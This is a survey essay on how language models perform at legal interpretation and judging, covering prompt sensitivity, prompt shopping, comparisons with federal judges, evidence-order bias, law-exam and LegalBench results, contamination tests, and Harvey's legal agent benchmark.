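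Choi's test seems closer to real use than a list of nine templates, because lawyers do rephrase whole questions. But Claude's paraphrases sometimes changed the wording substantially, and one that alters the facts slightly may deserve a different answer. A model's preference can also shift without changing its verdict, as when its probability for one reading falls from 95% to 60%. The insurance experiment handles both points better, since its wordings are logically equivalent and it counts verdicts. Both studies find prompt sensitivity despite having different weaknesses, so the finding is unlikely to be a product of either one's design.

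*Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025) reports a more favorable result, using questions based on cases that US courts had already decided. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the same answer as most laypeople on 78% of these questions, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez found that courts had adopted the majority's reading in about four out of five cases, and concluded that models can track lay consensus at least as well as courts do.

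This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects perfection from a model but not from a judge. But their errors differ. A court may depart from the popular reading because a precedent or another clause requires it, and it has to say so. GPT-4's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer matches the popular reading. Martínez also asked yes-or-no questions, the format in which GPT-4 did best on the insurance disputes.

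Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, looked for a test with an indisputable right answer. Grimmelmann and colleagues had objected that legal meaning has no such answer, so no experiment could validate the method. Arbel and Hoffman took real signed contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked laypeople, practicing lawyers, and models to predict it from the rest of the contract. Laypeople were right about half the time, which is twice the rate of chance, lawyers 59% of the time, and models 88% of the time. The models' answers were also consistent across different models and prompts.

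So prompt sensitivity isn't inevitable in legal questions. A long contract may hold enough evidence to outweigh a change of phrasing, whereas in the insurance disputes the models saw only a sentence or two of policy. But the models' success here is a reason to doubt them as stand-ins for ordinary readers. They beat laypeople by almost 40 percentage points, so they were not answering the way laypeople do. They were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Predicting what two negotiating parties wrote is useful to a court that must fill a gap in their deal, but success at it is little evidence of how a homeowner would understand a clause that her insurer drafted.

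### Do reasoning models do better?

At least one study has tested a reasoning model on questions like Belinda's. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Dawson Petersen, Abhishek Purushothama and Nathan Schneider, 2026) collected new human answers to disputes based on the same survey and put the disputes to GPT-5, with and without reasoning, using fewer wordings than the earlier experiment. Purushothama and colleagues summarize that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to rewording, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, similarly conclude from both experiments that the best commercial models depend less on wording than small ones do and match people to some degree, but can still give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question.

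Tests outside law suggest why consistency might improve first. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) put logic questions to two OpenAI models in several equivalent wordings. The smaller, GPT-5.4-mini, was consistent across 60.3% of the groups of questions without reasoning and 85.4% with it. The full GPT-5.4 was consistent across 86.6% either way, but reasoning raised its consistency on nested negation from 50% to 94% and sharply lowered it on questions about quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"). Nested negation caused much of the trouble in the insurance experiment, so reasoning models would probably handle that wording much more consistently in a rerun.

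A model can reason its way to the right answer to a logic question, but it can't work out from a policy's text alone that 17% of readers think the policy covers a tub of paint. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, found that models and people judge differently which conclusions a statement makes likely without guaranteeing them. Ni, Fan and colleagues, in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, warn against replacing human annotators with reasoning models when disagreement matters. Disagreement often matters in insurance disputes because courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in the policyholder's favor.

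The broadest recent comparison of models with laypeople on legal questions shows the same pattern, although it concerns what is reasonable, not what words mean. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models for 25 quantities, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take and how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering. They put the same questions to 500 people, about half of whom gave the figure they thought reasonable and the rest the figure they thought ideal. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models also favored governments and corporations more than people did, and their answers were closest to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. The researchers call these last findings suggestive.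 They told the models to answer without reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning would help.

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and one study of it is weak evidence about current models. So far, the objection that a model's verdict may differ from the public's has held up better than the objection that the verdict changes with the wording, which seems to apply less as models improve.

### Prompt shopping

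A party to a dispute can exploit a model's inconsistent answers through prompt shopping, which means rewording a question until the model gives the answer the party wants, then presenting only that exchange. Waldon and colleagues had warned that legal interpreters might deliberately abuse chatbots, and the insurance experiment suggests this could be easy. In 133 of the 138 disputes, GPT-4 answered "covered" to at least one of the nine wordings and "not covered" to at least one other. A court would probably find a question that began "Do you disagree" odd. But in the 46 disputes where the five milder wordings produced both verdicts, the question the party chose would mostly look innocent.

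Nine attempts is also very few. If each rewording independently had a one-in-ten chance of producing the unpopular verdict, a lawyer who tried 20 would have an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. Trying 20 takes a few minutes, and the lawyer can also switch models.

The experiments suggest a protocol that could limit this. Before anyone saw an answer, the court would fix the model, its exact version, its settings, the full set of wordings and the method for counting results, much as medical researchers register a trial before running it. Every answer would go into the record, and both sides could rerun the test. Newsom's advice to try several prompts and report the range would help, but it leaves the choice of prompts to the person who wants to use the result.

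Private testing of wordings is the hardest part to prevent. A party can try 200 wordings and then propose the most favorable one early, so fixing the wording early does not help if a party supplies it. A standard template that courts use in every case would be safer. It could ask each question with the options in both orders and avoid stacked negatives. If the answers differed, the court would treat the result as inconclusive. Requiring unanimity across the five milder wordings would have made GPT-4's results inconclusive in a third of the insurance disputes, which seems about right for a tool that judges would consult mainly in close cases.

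Arbel and Hoffman propose a "Choice of Model" clause, in which the parties to a contract name the model that will interpret it. This would stop them from looking for a favourable model after a dispute has begun, but they would still have to agree on what to ask it. The clause suits negotiated deals better than insurance, where the company writes the policy and would presumably choose the model too. If models do favour corporations, as Patel and colleagues tentatively suggest, an insurer would have an incentive to pick the one that favours them most.

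None of these rules would guarantee a correct answer. The smallest Llama model without instruction tuning gave the same answer to all five milder wordings in 109 of the 138 disputes, more often than GPT-4 did, but its best R² was 0.01. To screen out such a model, a court would have to test it on disputes for which somebody had already surveyed ordinary readers.

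## Models and federal judges deciding the same cases

Surveys of ordinary readers can check how a model understands a clause, but judges decide whole disputes, so it makes sense to compare an AI judge with human judges. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago Law School, did this by giving language models the same cases that other researchers had already used in two experiments with US federal judges.

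### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges received fictitious briefs that argued over a single, easily understood point of law.

The experiment used four versions of the case. The precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it, and the defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which had no bearing on the legal question. Each judge saw only one version, so about eight judges decided each.

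The defendant's character affected the judges' decisions, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would have more influence. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the same appeal and compared its decisions with those of 31 judges. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment showed a similar pattern. Tech.co's *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy* reports that GPT-4o followed precedent over 90% of the time and the students 85% of the time. It also reports that a sympathetic defendant swayed the judges' decisions 65% of the time. But each judge decided only one version of the appeal, so the experiment can show a difference between groups,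 not how often sympathy changed a judge's decision.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Their blog summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Claude drafted and they lightly edited, concludes that formalism is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture. That conclusion is too strong, because they tried only a set of prompts on one model, and further training might succeed where prompts did not.

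### A car accident and two possible laws

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious lawsuit over a car accident. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. Only one state's law capped the damages, so the injured person's compensation depended on which law governed.

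The judge was sitting in a third state and had to use that state's test for choosing between the other two states' laws. Wyoming uses a rule, under which the judge applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard, under which the judge applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The standard leaves more to the judge, who must weigh several connections, but when both parties live in one state, that state's law usually governs how much compensation is due.

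| | Accident in Kansas, parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties from Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| **Wyoming court (rule)** | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| **South Dakota court (standard)** | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party, which makes eight versions in all.

Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). Following Klerman and Spamann, they define an error as a departure from the law. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no errors under either the rule or the standard, although some other models did. The judges reportedly reached the legally correct result 52% of the time.

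Only two answers were possible, so random guessing would have scored about 50%, but the judges were not choosing at random. In a 2023 summary of their experiment, Spamann and Klerman report that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident anyway, and that there was some bias toward plaintiffs under both tests. Either habit alone would produce a score of about half, so the judges' score is compatible with systematic choices that did not follow the law. A judge who always chose the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming version and wrong in every South Dakota one. A judge who always chose the law without the cap would be right in one cell of each row of the table.

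The judges did somewhat better under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann reported fairly strong evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do. In the published version, they call the evidence weak at best, both for that claim and for the claim that the law affected the judges' decisions at all.

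The gap between 52% and 100% is too large to be explained by sampling chance, but it overstates the difference in ability. Fifty minutes is long for a laboratory experiment, but judges have more time in a real lawsuit and can give a technical question like this one to a law clerk. GPT-5's perfect consistency also comes from one model answering repeatedly, while the judges were 61 different people. One careful judge who decided the case 61 times would probably be consistent too. The human experiment had also been public for years when OpenAI released GPT-5, so the model's training data may have included it. That probably matters little, because both legal tests are standard textbook law, and a capable model could apply them without having seen the experiment.

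### A better judge or a worse one?

One reading of these results is that models follow the law better than the judges do. The war crimes appeal supports this reading most strongly. If two defendants did the same thing and the court upholds only the conviction of the less likeable one, it has treated them unequally for a reason it could not defend in public. By contrast, Fuller's judge, who lets the sleeping passenger go free, can point to the purpose of the rule against sleeping in stations, and another judge can check whether he has read that purpose correctly.

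Posner and Saran lean toward the other reading, that the model lacks judgment that judges gain from experience. Their main argument is that GPT-4o decided like a law student, and most people think experienced judges are better at judging than students. If they are better, their departures from precedent may reflect a learned sense of when strict adherence produces an injustice. The Claude-drafted summary included the suggestion that formalist AI could be valuable when emotion might cloud a judge's view, and Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

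The argument from students is weaker than it looks, because judges may well be better than students overall and still be worse at this task, perhaps because students have more recent practice at reading precedents closely. Spamann and Kloehn also describe the precedent they used as weak, and a judge can give a weak precedent little weight without defying the law.

The car accident case gives less support to the favorable reading of the judges' departures from the law. Sympathy had no detectable effect there, so the judges weren't responding to the people in the case when they departed from the law. Applying the old place-of-accident rule in a state that has replaced it looks much more like habit or error than wisdom. The lean toward plaintiffs is easier to defend, since a judge might think an injured person should be fully compensated. But the favorable reading depends on whether the departures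 led to better outcomes, which neither experiment tested.

Posner and Saran concede that "error" is a loaded word when the law is a standard. A standard gives judges discretion, and a judge who reaches an unexpected result may be exercising it. GPT-5's perfect score under South Dakota law therefore means that it gave the textbook answer every time. The case was not designed to include a good reason to depart from that answer, so it is unknown whether GPT-5 would have noticed one. Patel and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes treat a flexible standard of reasonableness as a fixed rule, which is a reason to doubt that it would have.

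Eric Alston and William Lehr describe the kind of case that would test this. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), they argue that judging cannot be reduced to computation when the law never anticipated the kind of facts involved, when settled facts still leave it unclear which side of a legal line they fall on, or when a judge must weigh values that have no common measure. The car accident involves very little of any of these. It is closer to the routine work that Hart accused rule skeptics of overlooking, and a tool that did such work without mistakes would be useful even if it were very bad at the rest.

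Consistency within one model also doesn't guarantee that different models will agree. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did. But Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, reports that models given the same facts advised breaking a contract between 3.9% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, and advising a client is a different job from judging. Still, a court that replaced one model with another might change how its cases are decided without noticing.

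### The order of the evidence

A formalist should ignore anything outside the legal rule, and the order in which evidence arrives is a clear example. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 ignore that order.

The researchers used simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case had a passage of incriminating evidence and a passage of exonerating evidence, and they reversed the order of the passages in half of the trials. Each model rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In some trials it gave only a final rating, and in others it also gave one after the first passage. Each model completed 720 trials under the basic instructions. The table gives the average final ratings.

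| Model and procedure | Incriminating evidence first | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Both models rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came last. Giving a rating halfway through also raised GPT-4o's final rating, whichever passage came first. Together, the two effects raised its average from 3.54 to 6.04 on the same evidence, crossing the middle of the scale. GPT-5.2's ratings changed much less. Its smallest difference, 0.23, may partly reflect which cases fell into which group, since the researchers assigned them at random and the six cases differed a great deal. After adjusting for the case, they still found a clear effect of order.

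In an earlier experiment, the comparison group of 120 Polish judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and laypeople also gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. Giving a rating halfway through amplified the effect of the evidence that followed for these participants, whereas it raised GPT-4o's final rating regardless of the order of the evidence.

Telling the models to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify the answer had small and inconsistent effects. The researchers told the models to reply with only a number and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. A model that worked through the evidence in writing might do better. Lowering the temperature setting barely changed the pattern, so the effect of order is not random noise.

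GPT-4o ignored the defendant's character in the war crimes appeal but was swayed by the order of the evidence in the Polish cases. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. In Posner and Saran's cases, the facts were settled and the model had to decide a question of law, and the irrelevance of the defendant's character is a rule found in any legal textbook. In the Polish cases, the model had to estimate how likely it was that someone had committed a crime, and no legal rule supplies that number. "Consistent formalist" therefore describes how these models answer legal questions that have textbook answers, but not how they weigh evidence, which is most of what happens in a trial.

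Experiments with models as jurors had similar results. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a study of GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in sexual assault cases. The models varied less than human jurors and had a higher threshold for finding guilt, but they showed the same psychological biases. Low variation can make a bias worse because the bias then affects every defendant.

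### Stated reasons and real causes

In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described three obstacles to replacing judges with models, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* One is that models cannot reliably explain their own reasoning. They produce plausible legal arguments, but he said "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions."

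The evidence-order experiment shows why this matters, although Bessis and colleagues did not ask GPT-4o for reasons. If it had written an opinion with each rating, the opinion would presumably have discussed the evidence without mentioning that the defendant seemed guiltier because the damaging facts came last. A defendant who appealed would then be arguing against reasons that had not decided his case.

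This objection to AI judges also applies to human ones. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's character affected the judges' decisions, but they never mentioned it in writing. This is the basis of another of Posner's obstacles, the "paradox of the official story." Judges may reach decisions for reasons other than the ones they give publicly. Models learn law largely from those public justifications, so they may reproduce how judges write without reproducing how they decide.

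This would explain GPT-4o's formalism fairly well. It would also explain why asking the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule didn't help, if what it learned about judges comes from their written opinions. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because scholars and journalists have written for a century about what actually influences judges, and the training data includes a good deal of that writing too.

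Posner's remaining obstacle is institutional, because judges work within a hierarchy of courts, deal with other jurisdictions, and respond directly or indirectly to political and social pressure. Neither of his experiments tests this, since each judge decided alone and the decision had no consequences. This obstacle may be the most durable of the three. A model could learn to give better reasons, but that would not make it answerable to anyone. Posner wants a person to decide cases that are close enough to go either way, because people can then argue about the decision.

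He expects judges to rely on AI more and more behind the scenes, and thinks that it may gain ground first in private arbitration.

### Persuasion as the test

If neither judges nor models reliably report why they decided as they did, perhaps we should judge their stated reasons on the merits. The law professor Eugene Volokh proposed this in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), before any model could write a decent opinion. He argues that the result matters, not the process that produced it, and that we should accept a system if it reliably writes opinions we regard as sound.

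In his test, a program and, say, ten average human performers carry out the same ten tasks, and a panel of ten experts evaluates the work without knowing which of it came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It doesn't have to be perfect, because the people it would replace aren't perfect, but it has to be compared with people suited to the role it would fill. A program proposed for the Supreme Court should be compared with experienced appellate judges, not the average state trial judge.

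For questions of law, the experts would score persuasiveness. Volokh reasons that a program that can write persuasive briefs could write one for each possible result and then choose the result with the most persuasive support. If the experts find the argument for that result persuasive, they have concluded that it is correct. He would introduce such programs gradually, first to draft opinions, and let them decide cases only after human judges had consistently adopted their drafts. He proposes a different test for findings of fact, which is sensible given what Bessis and colleagues found about evidence.

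Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues cases before the US Supreme Court, ran a similar but informal test in 2024. He gave Claude 3 Opus the parties' briefs in 37 cases the Court had decided that term and asked it to rule on them. Claude reached the Court's result in 27. Unikowsky wrote that in the other ten he was often more persuaded by Claude's analysis than by the Court's, and he concluded that Claude was already capable of doing a justice's job.

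The Supreme Court reverses the lower court in roughly two-thirds of the cases it hears, so a program that answered "reverse" every time would match it in about 25 cases out of 37, only slightly fewer than Claude's 27. Claude 3 Opus is unlikely to have recalled the outcomes, because its training data ended before that term began. Unikowsky's reaction to the opinions is more interesting but less rigorous, because he was the only evaluator and knew which opinions Claude had written. Volokh's test would hide the authorship because an expert who is impressed that a machine can write an opinion at all may grade it generously, and one who dislikes the idea may grade it harshly.

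*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Volokh's design, though the task was teaching rather than judging. Law professors chose the better of two answers, and they preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's in about 76% of its comparisons with professors' answers. They flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful to students, against 12.06% of their colleagues'. Current models would have a good chance of passing a contest of this kind.

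Many critics would not accept that as proof that models are fit to judge. Grimmelmann and colleagues reject using models to decide whole cases and write the opinions. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) raises an objection that better models would not remove. Even if a system accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, he argues, the prediction would come from correlations among features such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. The answer would match the one that legal reasons support, but those reasons would not have produced it.

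*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) offers some evidence against such a bleak view of what models do. It reports experiments on how models judge whether someone has broken a rule, and concludes that "some genuine conceptual competence seems to be at play," since memorization alone does not explain the results well. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that applying rules competently is not the same as deciding for legal reasons. Volokh could then answer that nobody demands the right kind of reasons from a doctor whose diagnoses are reliable.

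The comparison with a doctor is the weakest part of Volokh's argument because a ruling, unlike a diagnosis, often never proves right or wrong. In King v. Burwell, the majority and Justice Scalia reached opposite results in opinions that many lawyers found persuasive. When both sides have good arguments, readers can learn little from an opinion's persuasiveness about why its writer chose that side. A panel that reads only one opinion per case cannot tell whether the result would have changed if the evidence had come in another order. To find out, it could have the model decide each case several times, with the order reversed or the defendant made more likeable, and compare the verdicts before anyone reads the opinions.

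## Law exams, legal benchmarks and complete legal work

Most lawyers spend their days answering questions, reviewing contracts and drafting documents for someone else to check. The first tests of how well language models do this work were the exams that law graduates take.

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers in most US states. That percentile was probably too high. Eric Martínez argued in 2024 that it came from comparing GPT-4 with February candidates, many of whom had failed the exam the previous July. Compared with first-time candidates, he placed GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. Compared with people who had passed, he placed it at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. He reproduced its multiple-choice score but questioned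 how the original researchers had graded its essays.

### Short questions

Written answers have remained harder for models than multiple choice. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,537 questions in English and German from 340 exams in 116 law school courses. Some are multiple-choice, and the rest are open questions that require a long answer. Each open question comes with a reference answer and guidance on the expected steps, such as spotting the legal issue, recalling the rule and applying it. Models had particular trouble with open questions that require several steps of structured reasoning. Multiple choice can hide this weakness, because a model only has to recognize the right answer and can guess correctly among four options a quarter of the time.

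Fan and colleagues graded the essays with a combination of several model graders, whose assessments closely matched those of human experts. This agreement is good enough for an average over many essays, where small grading errors mostly cancel out, but may not be for a test in which missing one criterion means failing the whole task.

*LEGALBENCH*, by Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, presents a large collection of shorter tasks built with many contributors from law and computer science. Tasks include identifying which rule covers a situation, predicting an outcome, and identifying the purpose of a legal argument. The testing company Vals AI still runs the collection on new models. In its *LegalBench* results of 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (88.51%) and Gemini 4 Argon (88.30%). GPT-3.5 scored 64.37% and GPT-4 Turbo 80.46%.

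LegalBench no longer separates strong models well, because the top forty entries are within five points of each other. A perfect score may not be desirable. One question is "Where in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure are notice requirements described?" The official answer is Rule 4, which covers the notice that begins a lawsuit. One model chose Rule 5, which covers serving later papers, and was marked wrong even though it mentioned Rule 4 as another source of notice requirements. Vals AI explains that the question implicitly concerns notice of a suit, but a careful lawyer might have asked which kind of notice the person meant.

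### Has progress on law exams stalled?

In 2025 and 2026, Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and colleagues at the University of Maryland gave their own final exams to OpenAI's reasoning models and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. According to their summary in TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, o3 earned grades from A+ to B in 2025. GPT-5.5 earned two A+s, five grades in the A range and a B+ in 2026, although it used a higher reasoning setting.

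The professors suggest that performance may be reaching a plateau, but acknowledge that this may be noise in a small sample. They add that o3 arguably did better than its grades suggest, because its second-worst grade reflected human error. Its worst was in administrative law, where it missed the Supreme Court's overruling of the Chevron doctrine, which came after its training data ended.

It could easily be noise. Suppose that luck typically moves a grade by one step, such as from A− to A, and that each year covered eight exams. Luck alone would then typically shift the difference between the two years' averages by half a step. Even if GPT-5.5 had been a full step better than o3 in every course, the professors would have struggled to tell. The scale also stops at A+, so it can't record how far an answer surpasses the best student's.

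LegalBench covers many more questions, and its results give some support to the idea of a plateau. GPT-5.5 scored 86.52% against o3's 83.76%, which means about one-sixth fewer wrong answers. But GPT-5, from August 2025, had already reached 86.02%. OpenAI's models have therefore improved little on these questions since then, although this may be because the scores are nearing the highest that the benchmark allows.

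### Have the models seen the questions before?

LegalBench has been public since 2023, so some of what looks like legal skill may be contamination. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested models for contamination using SARA, a public set of US tax rules and short cases from 2020. They first showed models the original wording of an item among close rewordings and asked which was the original. After correcting for chance and for the models' bias toward certain answer positions, they estimated contamination at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 25% for GPT-4o.

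They then changed the numbers in the rules and the cases, so that a memorized answer would often be wrong, and recalculated the correct answers with a computer program. On yes-or-no questions that involve arithmetic, GPT-5 scored 98% on the originals and 73% when both the rules and the cases had new numbers. GPT-4o, which had shown little sign of having memorized the test set, scored 80% on both versions. Rewording the cases without changing numbers barely changed the scores. On questions that need no arithmetic, GPT-5 scored 90% with either wording.

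The 25-point drop probably exaggerates how much of GPT-5's score came from memory. Many of the new false statements give a tax bill only 1% to 5% away from the true one, so a small arithmetic error is enough to make a model accept them. When the researchers changed only the rules and kept the original statements, GPT-5 fell only to 85%. All twelve models, from Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 80% and 85% on that version. Models that differ so much in ability would normally have more varied scores, unless they were all failing the same questions. Errors in the recalculated answers or a few very hard questions could cause that.

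In a separate task, models calculate the exact tax owed, which avoids the problem of near-miss statements. The twelve models averaged 58% on the original cases and 50% when both sets of numbers changed, and GPT-5 fell from 80% to 74%. Contamination may therefore have raised scores on the original cases by several points, though some of the drop could come from harder arithmetic.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues also had the model translate each case into a logic program, then used ordinary software to apply tax rules that people had coded. GPT-5 scored 95% this way on all four versions of the yes-or-no questions with arithmetic. On the questions without arithmetic, it did better answering directly (90%) than through the program (81%). A firm calculating tax bills should probably use the model to read the facts and ordinary software to do the calculation.

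Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, found a much larger effect of rewording. They had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, to describe key people, things or events instead of naming them. Average accuracy on the law questions fell by 19.8 points, from 63.5% to 43.7%.

This is weak evidence of memorization. The test had only about 17 law questions, so each model's drop amounts to three or four questions. Describing a legal doctrine instead of naming it also adds a step to the problem and can make it ambiguous. As in the insurance experiment, a change of wording can alter an answer for reasons unrelated to memory. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B, all well behind current ones. GPT-4o's accuracy across all subjects did not fall. DeepSeek-R1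 got only 29% of the original questions right, little better than guessing, so something probably went wrong in the testing, perhaps in how the researchers extracted its answers.

### A whole assignment

In May 2026, Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, published the Legal Agent Benchmark, which tests models on the kind of assignment a junior lawyer usually gets, a folder of documents and a vague request. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes the first version, which had 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas. Harvey's team started from real client matters and split them into jobs that a partner would give an associate. The model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own and using tools to open, search and write files.

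One task concerns the $458 million purchase of a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions. Some of Crestview's contracts have change-of-control clauses, which alter the other party's rights or obligations if Crestview gets a new owner. The agent must find these clauses, assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. Its folder holds eight important contracts among other documents, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. The instructions are short, averaging fifty words across the benchmark, so the agent has to work out which documents matter.

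Experts wrote 57 pass-or-fail criteria for this memo. They cover nine legal problems that the designers planted in the files, with four to nine criteria for each. One requires the memo to report that a license from Pinnacle would stop being exclusive after the sale. Harder ones require it to total the financial exposure and reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently. A model grader marks each criterion, and the agent gets credit for the task only if the memo passes all 57.

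Vals AI runs the benchmark on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Two model graders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark every task separately, and the final score averages the share of tasks each one passes. Gemini 4 Argon came first in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* results of 19 November 2026, meeting 96.30% of the criteria but completing only 27.08% of the tasks (65 passes in 240 verdicts). The next two models had 60 passes each, so the order at the top may be due to chance.

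Models score lower on whole assignments than on short questions, and their ranking changes. The table shows LegalBench accuracy beside the first scores on Harvey's private tasks, from *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026).

| Model | LegalBench accuracy | Harvey tasks completed, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.52% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.30% | 4.2% |
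| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.25% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.60% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.12% | 5.4% |

GPT-5.5, which earned mostly As at Maryland and has the best LegalBench score of the five, completed about one task in fifty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the worst LegalBench score but came second on whole tasks. The models completed few tasks and their LegalBench scores differ little, so the two abilities may still be related. But LegalBench scores would have been a poor guide for a law firm choosing among these models. Harvey has since trained its own model from an existing one, and reports that the model improved substantially on agent tasks while staying strong on tests of legal knowledge such as LegalBench. This also suggests that the models failed mostly for reasons other than a lack of legal knowledge.

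The agents may have fallen short partly because they didn't routinely check their work. Grupen and colleagues found that agents that reviewed and then revised a draft had a pass rate 1.5 percentage points higher on average, a large difference given that the best model completed 7.1% of tasks. Agents that stopped after drafting had a pass rate 1.2 points lower. This is only a correlation, and Opus 4.7, the strongest model, also rechecked its work often, so rechecking may partly be a sign of a better model.

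### How much of the improvement is real?

The top score rose from 7.1% in May to 27.1% in November, but the testers fixed problems with the test between those dates. Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private tasks because no answer could meet them, and replaced a source document that didn't match its task. Under all-pass scoring, one impossible criterion makes every model fail the task. If each of the 17 was in a different task, up to 14% of the tasks were impossible to pass. Vals AI also fixed a problem that kept graders from seeing tracked changes in Word files, which they needed to see to grade contract edits.

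Vals AI's November board scored two models under the same rules, which allows a fairer comparison. GPT-6 Astra, from September, completed 7.08% of tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, completed 16.25%. The scores on this board show no sign of a plateau.

Harvey has a commercial interest in the results. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that the company has passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue. If models alone fail most legal assignments, law firms have a reason to buy a product built around them, and Grupen and colleagues conclude from their results that the strongest systems will be "multi-model from the start." But Harvey published its code and the full public set of tasks and criteria, so outsiders can inspect them, as Vals AI did in making its repair.

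### From 96% of criteria to 27% of tasks

The first version of the benchmark had about 75,000 criteria for a little over 1,200 tasks, or roughly 62 per task. If each criterion had a 96.3% chance of passing, independently of the others, all 62 would pass about 10% of the time (0.963^62). Gemini 4 Argon completed 27% of tasks, so its errors seem to cluster in some of them.

This calculation assumes that the private tasks have as many criteria as the public ones, that every list is the same length, and that all criteria are equally hard. Unequal lists alone would explain part of the gap. If half the tasks had 30 criteria and half had 94, the average would still be 62, but the expected pass rate would be about 18%, because tasks with short lists are much easier to pass.

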